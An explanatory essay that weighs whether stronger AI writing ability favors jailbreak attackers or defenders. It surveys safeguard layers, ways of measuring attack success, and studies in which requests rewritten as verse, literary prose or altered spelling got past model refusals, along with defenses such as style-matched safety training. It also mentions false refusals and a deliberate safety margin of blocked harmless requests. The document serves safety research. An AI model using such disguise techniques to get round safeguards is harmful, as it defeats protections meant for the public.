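# Whether Stronger Creative Ability in AI Favors Attackers or Defenders of Model Safeguards

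## The question and the two opposing arguments

A large language model is an AI system that produces text in reply to text. The companies that build these models use safeguards, which are measures meant to keep the models from helping with certain tasks, such as writing malware or designing a biological weapon. Some users try to get past them, often by rewording a forbidden request without changing its meaning.

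Models have become better writers. Creative ability here means skill at producing verse, narrative and persuasive text, judged by the quality and variety of the writing and how well it fits the reader. An attacker, who may be a person or another model, can use that skill to disguise a harmful request so that the target model doesn't recognize it, while a defender can use it to recognize such requests despite the disguise. It isn't obvious whether attackers or defenders gain more as the skill improves, and there is a respectable argument for each side.

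### Layers of safeguards

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Developers rarely rely on just one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released its model GPT-6 Astra, lists trained refusals, classifiers that run alongside the model, and offline detection and disruption of abuse.

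Refusal training happens before release. The developer gives the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them, until it learns to decline such requests. The refusal comes from the same network that would otherwise write the answer, not from a separate program.

A classifier is a second model that labels text as allowed or forbidden. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer. Systems differ in how they handle flagged text. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests that the classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, or to biology and chemistry. Anthropic said that any classifier was triggered in under 5 percent of sessions.

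A person might split a harmful project into many questions that each look innocent. Monitoring the whole account can reveal the pattern, which is visible only when the questions are read together. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest class of models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

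All of these layers sometimes block a harmless request, which is called a false refusal. Some false refusals are deliberate. In July 2026 Anthropic described a "safety margin", a band of mostly harmless requests that it would prefer to allow but blocks anyway, because a wider band lets fewer dangerous requests through. A defender could stop every attack by refusing every request, so a claim about a safeguard's strength means little without its rate of false refusals.

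Most of these safeguards also depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. UK AISI considers safeguards on the surrounding system and on user access largely infeasible once a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). Users can then also train the model to stop refusing requests.

### Measuring a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Many jailbreaks are narrow, working only in particular circumstances. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, which worries developers more because a serious harmful project takes many exchanges with the model. Xander Davies, who leads jailbreak testing at UK AISI, compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate harmful information in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of OpenAI's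 GPT-5. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant, and says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to at least narrow jailbreaks.

Researchers usually measure attacks by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden help within a stated number of attempts. A tester applies the attack to a set of harmful requests, and a person or another model judges the answers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often compare rates that don't measure the same thing.

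The number of attempts matters most. If one attempt works with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ independent attempts works with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. A request that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. One attack scored 89 percent and another 31 percent on the same model, but the first score used the best of 392 answers to each request and the second used only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave 160 requests in their original wording to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from 2023. They tried each request 50 times and got at least one success on 83 percent of them. An earlier study had reported 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, though with a different judge. A poem that gets fifty tries will probably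 beat a plain question that gets one, so that comparison can't show whether writing the request as a poem helped.

Judges make mistakes, too, and the mistakes needn't cancel out. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each of two models succeed exactly half the time, and the judge classifies about 80 percent of each model's answers correctly. The measured success rates are still 60 percent for one model and 46 percent for the other, because the judge errs toward "success" on the first and toward "failure" on the second. A judge that reads prose well and verse badly could similarly distort a comparison between the two.

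The test requests can also be flawed. One widely used set of "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps, and answering it is not a safety failure. One partial remedy is to test the same system twice. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, describes a method that measures how safely a system behaves first without any attack and then under attack, using the same criteria both times.

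Davies's team uses a different measure, the time its experts need to break a model. They took about 10 minutes to break one model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The team had broken every model it tried, so a yes-or-no record would have shown no progress. Davies calls the metric rough, but it does reflect the effort an attack takes.

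### The offense-defense balance

The defender may have needed a great deal of effort to gain those seven hours, so the investments of both sides have to be compared. Scholars of war call this comparison the offense-defense balance, which informally means the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives it a general mathematical form. Let $A$ be what the attacker invests, $D$ what the defender invests, and $F(A,D)$ the degree of success the attacker can expect. There are then two natural ways to state the balance.

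One is to fix a level of success $S^*$ and ask how much the attacker must invest to reach it:

$$R_{S^*}(D)=\frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D)=S^*\}}$$

A larger value means an easier attack. If a defender spends \$1 million and the attacker needs \$3 million to win, the value is one third. The other way is to fix the ratio of the two budgets and measure how well the attacker does. Garfinkel and Dafoe count money, capability or lost utility as investment. This suits AI models well, because an attacker may invest expert hours or computing power, while a defender's investment includes the classifiers it runs on everyone's messages and the harmless work it blocks.

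Both measures can change as budgets grow, even when both sides' budgets grow equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe show this with a simple model of software flaws. A program has $N$ flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use those it finds that the defender missed. If the attacker finds $A$ flaws and the defender finds $D$, the expected number of usable flaws is $A(N-D)/N$. With ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one and 2.5 if each finds five. The number falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero if each finds all ten. Equal growth therefore favors the attacker at first and the defender later, but only because the number of flaws is limited and the defender can eventually find them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a defender could ever reach that point in missile defense. It is an open question whether the ways of phrasing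 a request are more like software flaws or missiles in this respect.

### Three questions that sound alike

Whether better writing "helps attackers" can depend on whether "helps" means that attacks succeed more often, require fewer resources relative to defense, or cause more harm.

Suppose a new writing model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 10 to 20 percent. Meanwhile, the defender doubles its spending, and the new safeguards make each attempt take ten times as much work. Each success now takes the attacker five times as much work as before, while the defender spends only twice as much. The balance has moved toward defense even though attempts succeed more often.

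Harm also depends on other factors, such as how many people try and what the answer is worth to them. Anthropic's July 2026 post includes a draft scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks on four axes: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. Success itself is not an axis. If the gain over existing tools is zero, the scoring stops there. Anthropic's hypothetical example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, when no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner detects it today, so the same behavior adds nothing.

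The harm from jailbreaks also depends on timing. Anthropic said it aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks of Fable 5 slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. A company with that aim can accept that some attacks will succeed.

### One request in three forms

Both arguments rest on the difference between what a request asks for and how it reads. A harmless example is enough to show it. Someone who wants to bake bread can ask a model, "How do I make a plain white loaf?" The same person could write:

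> I've flour, water, yeast and salt,
> An oven, and the morning free.
> Tell me the steps, and where to halt
> And let the dough rise quietly.

Or they could ask for a short story in which a grandmother teaches a child to bake, in enough detail for a reader to follow along. The intent is the same each time, and a useful reply has to contain much the same quantities and baking times, but on the surface the requests have little in common. The first looks like a search query, the second is a poem, and the third doesn't ask how to do anything.

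### The attackers' argument

The case that better creative ability favors attackers runs as follows.

1. The form of a request affects whether a model refuses it, even when the intent stays the same.
2. Better writers produce more effective forms.
3. Defenses do not improve as fast as the writing does.
4. Attackers lack this writing skill today.

If all four hold, a model that writes well gives attackers something they need and don't have, and attacks will succeed more often or take fewer resources.

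The premise about better writers is a stronger claim than the premise about form. Verse might get past a safeguard that stops prose, even if good verse works no better than bad verse. In that case, improvements in creative ability would not make attacks more effective.

The premise about pace can hold even while safeguards improve every year, provided attacks improve faster. One indicator to watch is the capability gap, the difference in general ability between attacker and target, as measured by benchmark scores. Davies offers some support from experience, reporting that in two years of testing, each advance by defenders led the team to build more sophisticated attacks.

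The argument that stronger creative ability favors attackers assumes that a lack of writing skill holds them back. If the people who want forbidden help already write well enough, or can copy a working jailbreak from a public forum, a better writing model would save them little effort.

### The defenders' argument

The opposing case also has four premises.

1. A model that can write a disguise can also read one.
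2. It can restate a disguised request in plain words, so that a safeguard judges the content without the form.
3. It can generate examples of disguised requests for training other models to resist them.
4. A harmful answer must still be usable, so a safeguard can check the answer whatever the request looked like.

If these hold, every gain in creative ability also goes to the defender, who can apply it at several layers.

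The idea that writing and reading go together is not new. Davies recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to withhold harmful information, but has not seen evidence that this is the main source of the improvement so far. A paraphraser, a model that rewords a text while keeping its meaning, can restate the request. A canonicalizer is a paraphraser that turns every input into a single plain form, so it would turn all three bread requests into something like "The user wants a recipe for white bread."

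Adversarial training, which means training a model on generated attacks, uses the attacker's own skill for defense. Developers already use models to attack their own systems in bulk. OpenAI says that intensive automated testing of this kind found universal jailbreaks, and that the company improved its safeguards' coverage of them for GPT-5.6, the model before Astra. It also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds against new models to check that these attacks still fail.

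The last premise doesn't depend on understanding the request. Even if a user disguises a request for a bread recipe as a poem, a usable answer has to include quantities and baking times, and an output classifier can look for those.

The two arguments overlap more than they conflict. Someone who expects defenders to win can accept that the form of a request affects whether a model refuses it, and that skilled writers exploit this best. The main disagreement is about whether defenses will keep pace. On that question, the argument for defenders describes what a model can do but not how much work the defense would take. An attacker does extra work only when disguising a request, whereas a defender who checks for disguises also has to check the messages of ordinary users, nearly all of whom have disguised nothing.

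## Why the form of a request can change a model's response

The argument that better writing favors attackers assumes that a model may refuse a request in one form and grant it in another. The best-known evidence comes from November 2025, when Icaro Lab, a research group with members at Sapienza University of Rome, tested 25 models with harmful requests written as poems. The lab reported an average attack success rate of 62 percent for handwritten poems and about 43 percent for poems that a model had converted from standard harmful requests. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figures can't show how well today's models handle verse.

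The same lab later ran a close variant of the test on 31 models, most of them newer, in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026). Plainly worded harmful requests succeeded 3.84 percent of the time, while rewrites in literary and scholarly prose succeeded about 55 percent of the time. Style may not explain the whole gap, because the rewrites also changed the apparent task. The three models that judged the answers were also among the 31 tested. They were told to call an answer unsafe whenever they were unsure, which could inflate the rate for convoluted answers more than for plain refusals.

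Requests in verse have had only a small trial on 2026 models. *Adding Texture to the Dictatorship Eval*, an informal blog test, put 30 verse requests for help with authoritarian projects to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models complied 88 percent of the time. The blog copied its method from a prose test in which requests that were only euphemistic had reached about 78 percent compliance, so verse seems to have added little. The models resisted formal verse the most. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released Astra and Fable 5, which neither test covers.

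Even small, non-literary rewordings can change a model's response. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study, tested such rewordings on two models from OpenAI's older GPT-4 series. Both models refused more than 94 percent of the time overall, but for about a third of the prompts they refused, at least one rewording with the same meaning escaped refusal. That figure overstates the effect of a typical rewording because each prompt was reworded several times. Requests for text such as ransom notes escaped refusal far more often than requests for executable malware, which never did.

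### How refusal training can miss a style

A model first learns language from an enormous body of text, including sonnets, sermons and slang. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples, most of them in ordinary prose. The rewards used in this training don't determine which features of those examples the model responds to.

Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 harmful training requests are in prose and ten are in verse. A model that refuses because of the harmful aim gets all 10,000 right, while one that refuses anything resembling the harmful prose can miss all ten poems and still get 99.9 percent right. Their training scores are nearly identical, but the two models will respond quite differently to a new harmful poem.

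In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) traces the usual explanation for this failure to a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, who argued that safety training generalizes less widely than the abilities it constrains, a problem they called mismatched generalization. Verse is a good candidate for this problem because models read it well but have seen few harmful requests written in it.

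Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because some very common phrasing has a similar effect. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, took 2,134 requests from seven public collections of harmful requests and removed words that only specified a style, such as "create a list of". Of the 36 models they tested, 32 complied more often when the style words were present. Removing those words can leave a bare phrase that doesn't ask for anything in particular, so some models may have had less to comply with. But the effect persisted in a separate experiment with artificial style patterns.

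Requests for lists are common in the data that teach models to follow instructions. Xiao and colleagues found that the style words in requests where compliance rose were more common in the training data of OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. They suspect that a model learns to associate a familiar style with harmless requests. Lists and verse may therefore make refusal less likely for related reasons. In training, requests for lists and poems seldom called for a refusal, so the model had little reason to connect either form with refusing.

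### What happens inside a model that reads a poem

In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside Qwen3-14B, an open model with about 14 billion parameters. They gave it 1,197 harmful requests in prose and 1,200 poetic versions with the same intent. Three other models judged the replies, and people checked the verdicts. The model replied unsafely to 10.44 percent of the prose requests and 46.92 percent of the poems.

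A particular feature of poetry, such as rhyme, meter or imagery, might explain why models answer some requests as poems but refuse them as prose. To test this, researchers edited 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, removing such features from the poems and adding them to the prose. On average, editing one feature changed the outcome in about 16 percent of cases. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 successful poems into refusals. Adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 refused prose requests into successes, but this happened because the researchers had replaced openly harmful words to make the lines rhyme, not because of the rhyme itself.

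In further tests, the outcome was more closely tied to the presence of such words than to any poetic device. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that the poems worked partly because they lacked words the model had learned to refuse. Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute the rest of the effect to many small irregularities acting together, and if they are right, an attacker doesn't necessarily need to write good verse.

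To study how the model processes a prompt while replying, the researchers also measured its attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more weight to some earlier words than to others as it writes each new one. They recorded the attention weights over the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of every reply and condensed them into 72 numbers per prompt, one for each combination of three stages of the reply, four groups of the model's layers and six kinds of input word, such as figurative language, harmful content and punctuation.

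From these numbers they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a model's internal state contains some piece of information. The main probe was a logistic regression. It gives each number $f_i$ a weight $w_i$ and estimates a probability:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i f_i)}}$$

One probe estimated the probability that the prompt was a poem. Two others, one for prose and one for poems, estimated the probability that the reply was unsafe.

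| What the probe predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt was a poem or prose | 98.5% |
| Whether the reply to a prose request was unsafe | 67.3% |
| Whether the reply to a poem was unsafe | 65.8% |

Always guessing "safe" would have been right for 53 percent of the poems, so the attention weights contained only a little information about safety. More complex classifiers did about as well.

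The 98.5 percent is less impressive than it looks, because punctuation was the strongest clue to the format, and punctuation alone is often enough to tell a poem from prose. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the poems succeeded because the model mistook them for prose. The low accuracy on safety is harder to interpret. Sorokoletova and colleagues think the relevant computation probably happens in parts of the network they didn't examine. They also tested only one model and turned off its option to reason before answering.

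Recognizing a poem is a different task from recognizing a harmful request. A poem that asks for a bread recipe has the same form as a poem that asks for malware, but the same intent as a plain question about bread. A safeguard that blocked verse would stop the malware poem but also wrongly refuse the bread poem, and it would miss harmful requests disguised in prose.

### Teaching a style without losing refusals

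Companies often adapt a finished model to a particular kind of writing by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals even when every example is harmless. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on sets of 1,000 harmless instructions and answers, after filtering out answers with safety-related content. Some sets contained only requests for lists, others only requests for poems, and one kept a mixture of styles.

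The attack success rate rose after every kind of fine-tuning, and it rose most when the harmful test requests asked for the same style as the training examples. For example, a model fine-tuned to write poems became especially likely to comply when a harmful request asked for a poem. The increase was smaller when the training data included examples without any style words or covered varied styles. In this experiment the poem was the requested answer, whereas the Icaro Lab tests put the request itself into verse. The experiment therefore shows that refusals can depend on style, but it doesn't directly test disguised requests.

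Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy called SafeStyle, which adds a few safety examples written in the style the model is learning. For a model learning from 10,000 poem requests, they reworded 50 safety training examples as poem requests. The model then learns both the style and that some requests in that style call for a refusal.

One comparison tested SafeStyle against five other defenses on three models and six styles, including news stories, legal documents and code. The following figures are percentage-point changes from the original model for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on poems. Writing quality is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4o's, corrected for length.

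| Defense during or after fine-tuning | Attack success rate | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | +39.4 | +16.8 |
| Adding safety examples in their original styles | +16.6 | +16.9 |
| Adding safety instructions when the model is in use | +11.2 | +16.3 |
| Freezing the layers most involved in safety | +25.3 | +15.1 |
| Limiting changes to the first words of answers | +0.6 | +12.2 |
| Paraphrasing safety examples to mimic the fine-tuning data | +22.4 | +17.1 |
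| SafeStyle | −1.5 | +16.6 |

Limiting changes to the first words was nearly as safe as SafeStyle, but it lost about a quarter of the gain in writing quality, while SafeStyle lost almost none. On a Gemma model learning to write code, safety instructions lowered the attack success rate slightly more than SafeStyle did, but they also made the model worse at the style. The comparison doesn't measure false refusals, which matter for any method that teaches a model to refuse more.

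Fifty examples in 10,000 is a very small addition for a defender to make, and it's encouraging that matching the style made such a difference. But while a developer knows which styles its fine-tuning data contain, an attacker can choose another. Xiao and colleagues report that SafeStyle also remained effective on styles absent from training. If that result extends to disguises an attacker designs to be unusual, a developer wouldn't need to anticipate each one, but such disguises would be a much harder test.

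### Understanding a request and refusing it

It seems contradictory that a model can answer a disguised request but can't recognize it. To give useful help, the model must work out what the user wants, which should be all the information it needs to refuse. If so, disguise should stop working as models get better at understanding text.

Bin Safi tested whether models that can recover the meaning of a request also refuse it. The test used ten open models and 200 harmful requests in each of three languages. Each request appeared in its normal spelling and in an altered one, such as Arabic in Latin letters, which many Arabic speakers use online. On average, the models refused 93 percent of the requests in Arabic script but only 25 percent in Latin letters. When digits replaced some letters in the English requests, refusals fell from 98 percent to 48 percent.

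To measure understanding separately, Bin Safi showed the models an altered request with four possible meanings and recorded which option they rated most probable. The models wrote no reply, so refusals couldn't affect the result. The wrong options closely resembled the right one. Because small models tend to favor certain answer letters, the right option appeared in each position. Accuracy was above 76 percent in ten of the twelve combinations of model and spelling that gave valid results, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, identified the meaning of 78.5 percent of the Arabic requests written in Latin letters but refused only 5 percent.

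Understanding a request helped a little, but the models still refused only 18 percent of the requests whose meaning they had identified, compared with 8 percent of the rest.

Most of those replies weren't harmful, however, and the models usually wrote about something else. Only 1 percent of all 12,000 replies, to normal and altered requests together, contained specific and usable harmful content, so counting every missing refusal as a successful attack would have greatly exaggerated the danger. The models seem to have been able to extract the meaning when a question called for it, but not to have done so in an ordinary reply. When they converted the altered text back and then answered their own conversion, refusals rose in eleven of fifteen cases.

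That leaves the more worrying cases, in which a model does answer. Here the best evidence comes from the internal states of models. Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers that represents a model's state at a chosen point as it processes request $x$. Researchers average these states over a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, and subtract:

$$v=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x)$$

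The result $v$ is a direction in the space of possible states. A new request resembles the harmful set if its state lies far along $v$. The direction reflects whether the content is harmful if the researchers measure states at the last word of the request, but whether the model is about to refuse if they measure just before the reply begins.

The harmfulness and refusal directions are distinct. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) shifted a model's state along each one. Shifting it along the harmfulness direction led the model to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while shifting it along the refusal direction produced refusals without reversing the model's assessment of the content. According to a forum post about the same work, a model may also make a false refusal, internally classifying an instruction as harmless but refusing it anyway.

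In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found that role-play jailbreaks can leave a model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests intact where it reads the request but weaken it where the answer begins. Reversing some of these internal changes restored refusals.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how three kinds of jailbreak affected a model's harmfulness and refusal signals. One suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong, another suppressed the harmfulness signal, and a third suppressed both. In the last two cases, the model failed to detect the harm when it read the request. The harmfulness signal returned, at least partly, once the model was writing the harmful reply, but by then it was too late to change the response.

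The objection is largely right that a model which answers a disguised request has recognized the harm at some point. But a refusal does not necessarily follow, because a model can recognize harm without being disposed to refuse. Developers have to train it to connect the two.

Chua and colleagues did this directly. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ measure how closely the model's state aligns with the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. For each harmful training request, their method applies the penalty

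$$L=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is a chosen threshold. The penalty disappears only when both signals reach the threshold, so the model can't satisfy it by registering harm without also moving toward refusal. For harmless requests, the method penalizes either signal for being positive. It applies similar penalties to the opening of the reply, which covers cases where the harm only becomes apparent during writing. Another term keeps the model's behavior on harmless requests close to what it was before.

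The defense cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B, without increasing false refusals. Both models are small, and four known attacks can't represent everything an attacker might try after learning about the defense. But the improvement came from better use of information the models already had, so defenders may be able to stop many disguised requests without a model that understands disguises better.

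### Why larger models did not always do better on verse

More capable models are generally harder to jailbreak, but in the Icaro Lab poetry tests, smaller models often refused more reliably than larger ones from the same company. One possible reason is that a smaller model can't find the harmful request in the poem, so it gives a vague or irrelevant reply, which the test counts as "safe" just as it would a deliberate refusal. A small model may also refuse unfamiliar text without understanding it. A larger model that understands the poem lacks this accidental protection, and whether it does better depends on how well its training taught it to refuse the harmful requests it understands.

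On this account, safety could get worse as models grow before it gets better. The Gemma 3 models in Bin Safi's tests give this idea some support, although the requests used altered spelling, not verse. When harmful requests were written in Arabic with Latin letters, the 1-billion-parameter model refused 56 percent of them, the 4-billion model 24 percent, and the 27-billion model 74 percent. The largest model also gave specific harmful content in 4 percent of its replies to these requests, the highest rate of the ten models, so better reading apparently produced both more refusals and more harmful answers. For the other two altered spellings, refusal rates were also lowest in the middle of the size range.

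In Galisai and colleagues' tests of literary prose, larger models were sometimes more vulnerable than smaller ones and sometimes less. Attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5.4 than on the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini (30 percent against 23), and more often on Mistral's large model than on its small one (80 percent against 65). But they succeeded slightly less often on the larger of OpenAI's two open models than on the smaller. Xiao and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's size and how much style words raised its compliance.

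In the test by Galisai and colleagues, the company that trained a model was a better predictor of attack success than the model's size or capability. All three Anthropic models had attack success rates below 26 percent, and all four Google models had rates above 68 percent, although both groups ranged from small models to some of the most capable then available.

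## Which creative abilities are improving

The tests so far concern models that receive disguised requests. Whether models are also getting better at writing the disguises depends on what "better" means, because quality, variety and fit to the reader can improve separately.

Quality is how good a single text is. Higher quality would let an attacker hide a request in a story that reads like any other, and it would let a defender write training examples that resemble a skilled attacker's work. Variety is how much a model's texts differ from one another. An attacker needs it to find a disguise the defender hasn't seen, and a defender needs it to cover many disguises in training. Fit to the reader is how well a text works on its reader, and researchers usually measure it as persuasion. An attacker's reader is the target model, and the defender has an advantage because that model is its own and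 it can test examples on it as often as it likes.

### Quality in verse and fiction

In most of the recent tests of verse, readers guess who wrote a poem rather than rate its quality. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates each judged six poems, three by established poets and three by a model. They labeled 54 percent of the human poems and 52 percent of the model's poems as human. Sixteen judges who knew English poetry did no better in *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026). They were right in about 45 percent of 320 judgments and mistook more than half of the human poems for machine work. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), some automatic detectors outperformed four readers who had over ten years of education in classical Chinese poetry and each read 600 poems.

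These results don't show that the poems were equally good, because readers may think one poem is better than another even if they can't tell who wrote them. The model's poems in the first test also came out of a workshop, so they are a poor guide to what a model writes when someone simply asks for a poem.

The fiction tests do measure preference. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave the same task to 28 graduates and students of leading American writing programs and to three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each had to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors. The trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing who had written them, and no writer judged their own work. The two groups made 10,920 judgments in total.

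When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers thought the AI wrote better. The researchers then fine-tuned OpenAI's model on the complete works of each of 30 authors. After this, the researchers estimated that the trained readers preferred the quality of the AI's writing in 58 percent of comparisons and the general readers in 70 percent.

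*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper with nearly the same design, reports a similar reversal. Its 28 experts chose the human text 82.7 percent of the time before the AI was fine-tuned, but chose the AI's text 62 percent of the time afterward. Its 131 lay judges preferred the AI's text both before and after. Lay judges tended to praise writing for being clear and easy to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and the inner lives of characters. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found a group of mostly lay readers who put readability and rich language first.

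It isn't clear that either group's taste matters for a jailbreak, because openly harmful words mattered more than any poetic device in the tests on Qwen3-14B.

The comparison with the most readers, a New York Times quiz, was also the least controlled. More than 86,000 people took the quiz, which had five pairs of short passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI's versions, according to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*. A blog post, *AI or Humans?* (2026), points out that Anthropic's Claude had picked the human passages and that some of them weren't especially good. FlowingData (2026), a site about data visualization, adds that short passages don't require sustained coherence and that longer ones would probably favor human writers. The short length matters less for safeguards, since a disguised request can also be short.

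### Variety

A model can write well and still write much the same thing every time. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as requests for slogans and metaphors. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared pairs of embeddings $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity:

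$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

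Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so their embeddings are similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also repeat one another a lot.

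The repetition is easier to judge in a single example. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. They summarized the variety with an effective number of metaphors,

$$N=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of metaphor $i$. Ten equally common metaphors give $N=10$, and one that hardly ever appears adds very little. For the answers that committed to a single metaphor, $N$ was 1.86. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, though, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse.

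There is less evidence on verse. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, cites an earlier analysis in which AI-written English poems were less diverse than those by humans in several respects, including meaning.

Repetitive output would make model-written attacks easier to anticipate, but it would also leave holes in a defender's training data. Suppose that disguises fall into kinds, that kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of what a model writes, and that training on one example of a kind is enough to stop all others of that kind. After a defender has trained on $n$ randomly chosen examples, the expected share of new disguises that it can't stop is

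$$M(n)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

In an invented example, one kind makes up 80 percent of a model's disguises and twenty others make up 1 percent each. After 50 examples, the defender misses about 12 percent of that model's new disguises. If the model instead wrote a hundred equally common kinds, the defender would miss about 60 percent. If models from different companies write alike, the defender can also generate useful examples with its own model, without knowing which one the attacker uses.

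In the repetitive case, about 40 of the 50 examples are the same kind, and the defender has probably never seen 12 of the 20 rare kinds. Attackers who write disguises by hand, or discard every one that fails, will tend to end up with the rare kinds. A defender who wants the benefit of training on varied attacks therefore has to ask for variety deliberately, and the result with prompts suggests that this needn't take much effort.

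Fine-tuning can also make a model's writing harder to recognize as AI-written. In the fiction study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a commercial detector flagged 97 percent of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models. Defenders may therefore be unable to rely on style to recognize model-written attacks.

### Persuasion and what increases it

The largest experiments by far are on persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in Britain each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

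The study separated the effect of a model's scale, measured by the computing power used to train it, from the effects of post-training and prompting. Post-training is everything a developer teaches a model after it has learned language from its original training text.

| What changed | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | +1.59 |
| Ten times the compute, models with identical post-training | +1.83 |
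| Ten times the compute, models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32, not reliably above zero |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of equal scale | +3.50 |
| A second model picking the most persuasive reply, open models | +2.32 |
| The same method, developers' finished models | +0.63 |
| Training open models on earlier successful conversations | +0.26, not significant |
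| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.43 |

Scale makes models more persuasive, but post-training can matter more. The difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o was larger than the gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute. With a second model choosing its replies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. If the same is true of writing disguises, an attacker wouldn't need access to the largest models.

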